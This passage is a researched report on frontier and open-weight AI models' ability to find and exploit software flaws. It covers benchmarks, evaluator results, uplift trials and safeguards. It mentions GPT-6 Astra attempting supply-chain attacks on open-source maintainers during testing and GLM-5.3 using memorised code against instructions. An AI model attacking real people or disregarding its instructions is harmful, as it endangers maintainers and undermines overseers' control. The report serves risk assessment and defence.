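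Irregular's test results for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this. The model succeeded in every short exercise in network attack but in only 52% of the exercises in evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% in evasion, so the newer model had improved in other areas but hardly at all in this one. Irregular published no comparable figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in that assessment, and later models may evade detection better.

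Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* is more optimistic about defence. It reports that when the company's automated defender closed connections and changed rules during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. In several simulated military networks, the defender stopped every attack. Alias Robotics was promoting its own technology, so the figures need independent confirmation.

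### AISI's and the NCSC's readings

AISI says that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results. The institute also thinks that the models' research behaviour suggests abilities beyond those the range required. If a model solves every run, the test does not show where that model's limit lies.

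This reading is reasonable for the models' underlying ability, but not for their performance on the test AISI designed. The router's settings and the disabled protections made Zero Energy easier than intended, so the same models might score below 12 of 12 on a corrected version.

The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. In it, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the test results are not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

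These reservations are compatible with AISI's claim. AISI is describing what the models can do under favourable conditions, whereas the NCSC is asking how often an attack would succeed against a real organisation. AISI acknowledges that an attacker would still have to gain initial access, get past the model's safeguards and avoid or outpace the defenders.

Haigh, however, considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. He notes that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time. His estimate draws on the NCSC's knowledge of British networks as well as on the test, and he gives no figure for how many networks could be at risk.

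Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened and reports that the same model broke into it every time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the testers have no common definition of "hardened". Zero Energy had old patches, a disabled Windows protection and a mistake in the router, so it could have been better protected.

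For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models both from outside it and with access already gained. The two tests will separately measure whether models can get in and what they can do once inside, which the router mistake mixed together.

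## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

UK AISI built Zero Energy for testing, but other evaluators give models real software to attack, such as browsers, databases, phones and the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). By autumn 2026, the best models could find unknown flaws in such software and sometimes turn them into attacks on current releases. In a test on a wide range of real products, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed most of the challenges.

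The work divides into four tasks, usually in rising order of difficulty:

- Recognition: spotting a flaw that people already know about.
- Reproduction: writing an input that triggers a known flaw, starting from a description.
- Discovery: finding a flaw that nobody has reported.
- Exploitation: turning a flaw into a working attack on software with its normal protections.

Exploiting a publicly known flaw is usually easier than finding an unknown one, but finding an unknown flaw in a small, home-made website may be easier than exploiting a publicly known flaw in a browser.

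### Recognising a known flaw

Early tests on real web applications mostly measured recognizing and exploiting flaws together. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 flaws from a US government database, each rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The agent attacks a working copy of the application. The best agents of early 2025 exploited up to 13% of the flaws, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) scored agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in 40 cases from bug bounties, the rewards that software owners pay for reports of flaws.

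More recent figures come from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws in XBOW's tests of web applications, compared with 40% for GPT-5. XBOW can only calculate a miss rate for flaws it already knows about, so these figures measure how well the models find known flaws. CyberScoop doesn't give the number of flaws, so the margin of error is unknown.

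XBOW also compared models with and without access to the source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. XBOW says this is because success depended on the ability "to reach and prove a vulnerability against the running system".

Suppose the library's website has a staff page whose code doesn't check for a login. A model reading the code would reasonably suspect a flaw, but the web server might block outside visitors from that page. Requesting the page from the running site shows whether outsiders can reach it.

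In the same tests, Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reading source code but less effective at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Its results also fell sharply when it had no access to the live site. XBOW sells live testing, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that such testing matters, but the conclusion is plausible. This conclusion applies to web applications, and Mythos Preview did much better at exploitation in tests on other kinds of software.

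### Reproducing a flaw from its description

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of whether an agent can reproduce known flaws. It uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. Checking both versions makes it unlikely that an agent gets credit for triggering a different flaw.

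Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. CyberGym tests models only on errors in how C or C++ programs handle memory, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models would do on web applications.

Scores have risen quickly. The 2025 results below come from Wang and colleagues, and the later ones are Anthropic's own, as reproduced on a web page also titled *CyberGym*:

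| Model | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning (2025) | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% |

Part of the rise may come from better scaffolds or from contamination. Wang and colleagues found no strong effect of contamination on 2025 models, but every flaw in the set was public by April 2025, so later models could have been trained on more of the reports and patches.

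A crash proves that a flaw exists, but attackers usually need more than a crash, and defenders also need a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the approach to the whole sequence of discovering, demonstrating and repairing a flaw, using 920 flaws from 139 projects.

### Finding unknown flaws

Models were already finding zero-days in 2025. Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 open-source projects without telling them what to look for, and the agents found 25 previously unknown flaws. Another nine turned up by accident during the benchmark, for a total of 34. Such finds are hard to compare between models because they depend on which software researchers examined and when.

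Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark designed to make the comparison fair. The agent gets a real product, such as a phone, a router or a database, with a fixed starting point and goal. For example, it might start as a phone app without special permissions and have to obtain a private file. The designers don't plant flaws or suggest a method of attack. To prove success, the agent must produce a hidden string that it can only get by reaching the goal.

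Irregular also records partial progress. For example, it may install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the agent access only to the browser, which should not be able to detect other apps. If the app's name then appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches its goal.

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and doesn't say who paid for the work. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty:

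| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the predictions don't separate these two levels well. Nobody knows how difficult an attack is until someone finds a way to do it. The improvement between the models is better evidence, because both were tested on the same version of the benchmark.

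The 86 solved challenges do not represent 86 zero-days. Some can be solved with a flaw that is already public. Astra did find several new ones, which Irregular describes in general terms:

- In a widely used database system, a flaw let someone with network access run code on the server.
- In the JavaScript engine of a common browser, a flaw let a web page run code inside the browser process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer.
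- On an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

Astra succeeded every time on Irregular's short exercises in vulnerability research and exploitation. It scored 38% on FrontierCyber, which is harder because it involves attacking real products in which nobody has confirmed that a suitable flaw exists.

The largest recent counts of flaws and exploits come from GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), OpenAI credits the model with helping to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. An automated process using the model also produced 948 exploits that give an ordinary Linux user administrator rights.

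The 948 exploits could represent far fewer flaws, because several exploits can use the same flaw. The Firefox figure does count flaws, but both the count and the severity rating come from OpenAI's announcement. Mozilla's security notices would be better evidence, because Mozilla has to decide which reports are genuine before it can fix the flaws.

### Building exploits for known flaws

Evaluators measure exploitation separately from discovery by giving the model a known flaw. Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the source code and the patch, and has to attack the unpatched version with all its normal protections on. It has 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one use of a tool.

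ExploitBench divides the work into 16 capabilities on five levels, which a program checks automatically. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each level in at least one of three attempts:

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Controls memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
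| Gets past V8's sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most models could trigger flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly got past V8's sandbox. GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's coding tool instead of the standard scaffold.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and that Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts and results. One exploit from Mythos Preview particularly impressed Lee. It was almost perfectly reliable, whereas the public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. It used an approach that Lee and another researcher had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

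Complete success on ExploitBench is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab. The browser's outer sandbox still separates that tab from everything else, so the attacker doesn't control the computer.

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software and shows how much standard protections help. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, collected 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. The researchers first ran every task with the protections off. They then repeated the solved tasks with the protections on:

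| Target | Flaws | Mythos Preview, protections off | On | GPT-5.5, protections off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 29% of the tasks it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 on 18% of its own. These figures probably overstate the effect of the protections. Agents are inconsistent, so they would have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt anyway. A fair comparison would also repeat the solved tasks with the protections off.

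Not every unsolved task reflects a lack of skill. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and Mythos Preview continued to solve new tasks when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw unexploitable.

University researchers designed ExploitGym and its methods. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave advice and helped with some experiments, and Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview. AI judges checked whether each exploit used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 58 exploits by hand. One judge agreed with their labels in all 58 cases, and the other agreed in 56.

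The Hacker News reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. Mythos Preview had 157 successes in May, a score of 17.5%. If OpenAI used the same time limit as the May test and also switched the protections off, the best score nearly tripled in six months.

ExploitBench is no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, but it suspected contamination and built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On these newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

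Contamination may explain much of the fall from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, since Google keeps improving V8's protections. Either way, 39% is the better estimate of how often Astra can exploit a recent flaw of this kind.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem in a similar way, by testing Anthropic's models on 12 flaws that became public after the models' training data ended. The flaws were in smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview was given eight tries at each flaw, and it exploited all 12 and took funds worth $35 million. The benchmark is Anthropic's own, but the company has published the tasks and the software that runs them, so others can repeat the test.

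### Complete attacks on current products

An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer through its browser. One flaw gives the attacker control of the page's process, and another lets them break out of the outer sandbox. Until 2026, few people could build such exploit chains.

OpenAI had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, this took 29 hours. The test version of the browser turned out to lack some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown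 flaws and, within 12 hours, used them to turn an ordinary user account into an administrator account.

The second browser result is more important because it removes the obvious objection to the first. But OpenAI has not named either product, since users may still be running unpatched versions, so outsiders can't check how well protected the products were.

Anthropic did name its targets. In October 2026 it described five attacks by an unreleased model, after the makers of the products had fixed the flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) compared the claims with public records:

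| Product | What the attack achieves | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A web page runs code on a Mac | Fixed on 20 October |
| Safari | A web page reads data from other sites where the user is logged in | Fixed on 29 June |
| Android | Someone holding a locked phone copies its data | None found |
| Windows | An attacker crashes a server over the network | Fixed in April, with no finder named |
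| Linux | An attacker takes full control of a server over the network | Fixed on 15 October |

The Windows and Linux attacks work only on servers that use a particular network feature. Anthropic says it reported 62 serious flaws in Chrome to Google, 13 of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. Google's release notes credit an Anthropic employee, "assisted by Claude", for some of them.

These records confirm that the flaws were real and that Anthropic reported at least some of them. They don't show how much of the work the model did. Anthropic says the model needed little human involvement but doesn't specify what people did at each step.

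XBOW built a similar chain with a publicly available model. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the company combined three flaws in Chrome within six days to run code on a Windows computer, and values the result at $250,000. Google has since fixed all three flaws. Security specialists worked with the model, so the case is stronger evidence of how much a model can speed up experts than of what it can do alone.

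### OpenAI's case for the Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating. It cited Astra's results on the two versions of ExploitBench, two zero-days that Astra found and used during the newer version, and the expert assessments of the browser and operating system.

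This evidence mainly concerns the threshold's first condition, on zero-day exploits. It strongly suggests that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Two other parts of the condition are more open to dispute.

The first is that the model must succeed in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests also covered a database, a phone and a browser engine, but recorded no success against a fully hardened target. The outside test closest to OpenAI's claim therefore did not reproduce OpenAI's strongest result. This doesn't refute the claim, since OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more time or better tools.

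The other disputed requirement is that the model work without human intervention. In its summary, OpenAI makes the weaker claim that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". In the browser test, people noticed the missing protections before Astra adapted its attack. That may have been their only contribution, but OpenAI calls the tests "expert-led", so they may have done more.

Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. Researchers with full access to Astra could repeat the public ExploitBench test, which uses old software flaws, but not the private version. The zero-days will become easier to verify once vendors publish their fixes and credit whoever reported the flaws. UK AISI's Zero Energy results support the rating only through its other condition, which concerns novel attacks.

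OpenAI had reasons both for and against overstating the result. A Critical rating advertises a powerful model, but it also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. A cautious company might also give the rating before the evidence was conclusive, since wrongly withholding it would be more dangerous than wrongly giving it.

### False positives and the work of confirming reports

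A false positive is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist or can't do any harm. Most of the benchmarks above provide little information about how often models produce false positives, because they give credit for a crash or a working exploit without counting mistaken claims. XBOW's miss rate measures the opposite error, where a model overlooks a real flaw.

Even a low rate of false reports can create a lot of work, because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose a model examines 10,000 sections of a program, of which 10 contain a flaw. If it misses 10% of the flaws and wrongly reports 1% of the sound sections, it produces 9 correct reports and about 100 false ones. At one hour per report, the maintainers would spend about 109 hours to confirm 9 flaws.

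The best remedy for false reports is to require the model to supply an input that crashes the program, so that a computer can discard most of them automatically. People still have to review the crashes, because one flaw can cause many and not every crash matters for security. In the 2025 search of 431 projects, GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed zero-days.

Irregular points out that a real flaw may be harmless in practice, because the faulty code doesn't run in the product's usual setup or because an attacker can't reach it. Confirming that a flaw is dangerous therefore takes a working exploit or an expert's judgement. Irregular checks complete successes automatically but has experts review partial ones. ExploitGym's two AI judges disagreed about 19 of the 313 successes they both assessed, and people had to decide those cases.

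When Wang and colleagues published their CyberGym results, maintainers had patched only 10 of the 34 zero-days the researchers had confirmed.

### The cost of a finding

Counting only successful attempts understates the cost of an exploit. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's 898 attempts cost about $31,000 in total and produced 120 exploits with the protections off. That is roughly $260 per exploit, compared with about $23 for each successful attempt alone.

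Exploits for fully protected software cost more. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost an average of $204 each. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. That is much less than the $10,000 Google offers for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The estimate leaves out the salaries of the people who prepared the test, and the model didn't have to find the flaws itself.

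How agents work together can matter as much for finding vulnerabilities as the price of the model. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while a coordinated group found 266 using 27 million. Coordination cut the tokens used per vulnerability to about a third.

These token counts look very low for 15 projects, since UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for a single attempt at an apprentice-level task. They may refer to one project or one agent, which would raise the number of tokens per finding but leave the ratio the same. CyberScoop also doesn't report how many of the 266 vulnerabilities the maintainers confirmed. If the coordinated group produced more false positives, people would spend more time checking its reports, which could offset part of the benefit of using fewer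 tokens.

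## What novices and open-weight models can now do

In late 2025, the US research institute RAND gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges, and almost none completed the harder ones, even with an AI chatbot. By April 2026, an AI agent could solve each of the same challenges in under an hour. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also catching up with the best closed models, and UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that they were four to seven months behind. More people therefore seem to be gaining the ability to carry out skilled attacks, but RAND tested the agent without any novices, and open-weight models still fail at much of what the leading models can do.

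### From a model's score to a person's result

A benchmark score measures what a model achieves when a scaffold runs its commands directly. A person using a chatbot has to run the right commands, notice which lines of the output matter and report them accurately. A novice can make mistakes at each of these steps, and so achieve less than the model would alone, even if the model's advice is sound. An experienced person may achieve more, for instance by noticing that the model has returned to an idea that already failed.

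In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to a group with AI or a control group without it, then give both groups the same tasks and time limit. The uplift is the share of people who complete a task with AI minus the share who complete it without AI. If 30% of the AI group and 12% of the control group completed a task, the uplift would be 18 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill from those who don't.

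A comparison of novices with and without AI is easier to interpret when the study also tests experts and models alone, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did for computer-based biology work. Comparing novices with experts shows how much of the skill gap AI closes. Testing the models alone shows whether novices lower the models' performance.

### RAND's trial with participants

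*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use leading models of August 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1. They used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

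The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three complete attack chains of varying difficulty. Some participants were novices, while others had a technical background and sometimes a little cybersecurity experience.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
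| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Most of the estimated uplifts in completing a chain were not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. But the trial was too small for this to show that AI made no difference. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size can be as large as 22 percentage points, so an uplift of 18 points could be due to chance. The true uplift might have had to be about 30 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

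Almost everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, so the trial could hardly detect any uplift in completions on them. It does show that 2025 chatbots did not make these attacks easy.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to continue, but did not help equally with every later step. The speed figures are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, their times would make the speed gain look smaller than it was.

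Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and one in five (about 16 people) had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured how much help people got from models with their safeguards on.

The larger estimates for novices fit earlier studies in which AI narrowed skill gaps, but a Hack The Box competition had the opposite result. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams did better with the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the weaker teams that used it may have differed from those that did not. RAND's design is more reliable on this point, though its estimates are imprecise.

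### The same challenges with an agent

In a June 2026 RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

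Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without expertise. They infer this from a follow-up that tested the agent without new participants. The inference is reasonable, since a novice could have written similar prompts, but a novice might not notice that a process has hung. In a CTF, the flag shows the user that the attack has succeeded. In a real network, a novice would have to judge whether the agent had achieved anything, and a model might refuse requests that it accepts in an exercise.

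One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target. RAND treats this as a warning about systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an attack. Because of this reuse, not every success in the follow-up was independent.

RAND changed two things between the trial and the follow-up, the model and the way of using it:

| Models | Person with a chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
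| Leading models of August 2025 | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

With two of the four combinations missing, nobody can calculate how much each change contributed. Other tests suggest that both mattered.

Models have become better at carrying out cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 NCSC finding that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best one 18 months earlier. Both models worked autonomously, so the move from chatbot to agent can't explain the gain. Part of the gain, however, came before August 2025. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports a similar change in tests by the security company Forescout. In Forescout's earlier study,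 93% of the models failed to develop exploits. In its newer one, half of the 2026 models built a simple exploit on their own.

Agents built on much older models can also succeed at easy tasks. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) connected GPT-4o to a beginners' hacking game through software that sent one command at a time. The model solved 18 of 25 levels unaided and two more after hints. Some of the levels it failed needed several connected commands, which a fuller agent such as Claude Code can handle.

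In June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a competition for technology companies, where it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more over the next two days. In April, it had solved none of the challenges in the qualifying round of DEF CON's much harder contest. An agent using one of the better 2025 models might therefore have beaten most novices on RAND's easiest chain but got stuck on the others. RAND could test this by running Claude Code with Opus 4.1 on its own challenges.

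If the agent software accounts for most of the change, an older open-weight model could improve just as much once someone gives it better tools. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, claims that agent software can dramatically increase a model's cyber capabilities.

An attacker's skill seems to limit their range of techniques less than one might expect. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that, among 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These figures count techniques, not successful attacks.

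### How far open-weight models are behind

UK AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. When AISI made its comparison in mid-2026, the leading open-weight models were GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, both Chinese.

| Model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
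| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The institute had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its new headline figure is 4 to 7 months, but this doesn't cover V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack. V4-Pro did worse on that test than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading cyber models even when it came out.

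GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four of AISI's difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also regards the longer lag on ranges as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a model four months behind the leader has a horizon about 55% as long, falling to 36% at seven months and 23% at ten. The comparison is also weak evidence of how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose results in April 2026 were well above the earlier trend.

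Open-weight models are cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would buy about 70 with V4-Pro, though repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI did not adapt its test setup to the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, matching AISI's result for the model on short tasks.

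### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it before the company published the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models.

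Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. The average number of steps it completed is close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and provides the initial access.

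On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading US models averaged 20. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also achieved none under the benchmark's standard conditions, so this result alone doesn't show that Kimi K3 is far behind every closed model of spring 2026. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

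Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

GLM-5.3 was much closer to the leading models in Anthropic's tests of exploit development. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Like GLM-5.2, it came closer to the leading models on a single skill than on a long attack.

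Memorised code may have inflated some of GLM-5.3's other results. Realtid reports that in one Irregular test, the model repeatedly used memorised code, although the researchers had told it not to. In a separate test with flaws planted in open-source software, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the model's successful runs.

Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ. The Straits Times reports that NIST, of which CAISI is part, put it at around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag, using a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The choice of tests can therefore change the estimate by two or three months, which is as much as the lag appears to have narrowed since 2025.

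### What the NCSC expects in 2027

In December 2026, after two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said open-weight models would probably have comparable cyber capabilities during 2027. He based this on open-weight models lagging frontier models by four to six months, according to Help Net Security.

The prediction does not depend much on the exact lag. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026, so a six-month lag gives March 2027, and even the ten-month lag of some 2025 models gives July. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, and ten months after that is October 2027.

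The weaker assumption is that open-weight developers will keep up when frontier models suddenly improve. Three months after Mythos Preview's large improvement in April, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best US models, but a month later GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one set of exploit tests. A developer could also decide not to publish the weights of a model as capable as Astra.

### Safeguards and vetted access

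Developers of closed models train them to refuse harmful requests and surround them with systems that screen requests, monitor accounts and ban users. Evaluators often switch off these protections to measure everything a model can do. AISI did so for Zero Energy, and UK AISI and CAISI disabled the surrounding systems of the US models they compared with Kimi K3.

The public versions may do much less. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused about nine in ten attempts at Cybench. A score with safeguards off better indicates what an approved user can do, or what might happen if protections fail. To estimate what a novice can do with a public model, researchers need a trial with safeguards on, as in RAND's study. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

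For open-weight models, the difference largely disappears. The developer can't monitor or ban people who run a copy on their own machines, and CAISI notes that these users can get around any remaining safeguards. GLM-5.2 had few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. A weaker open-weight model may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed model that refuses to help.

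So far, though, most documented criminal use has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. This may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can detect and report misuse of their services, while nobody can monitor a model on a private computer in the same way.

Developers offer vetted access to help defenders without giving everyone the same capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. This lets defenders look for flaws in their own systems before open-weight models reach the same level. A small organisation such as a village library is unlikely to register, but it would benefit if the maintainers of its website software did.

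Z.ai used a temporary version of this approach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Vetted security partners could examine the model during that time. Two weeks may be enough to find some serious flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a patch.

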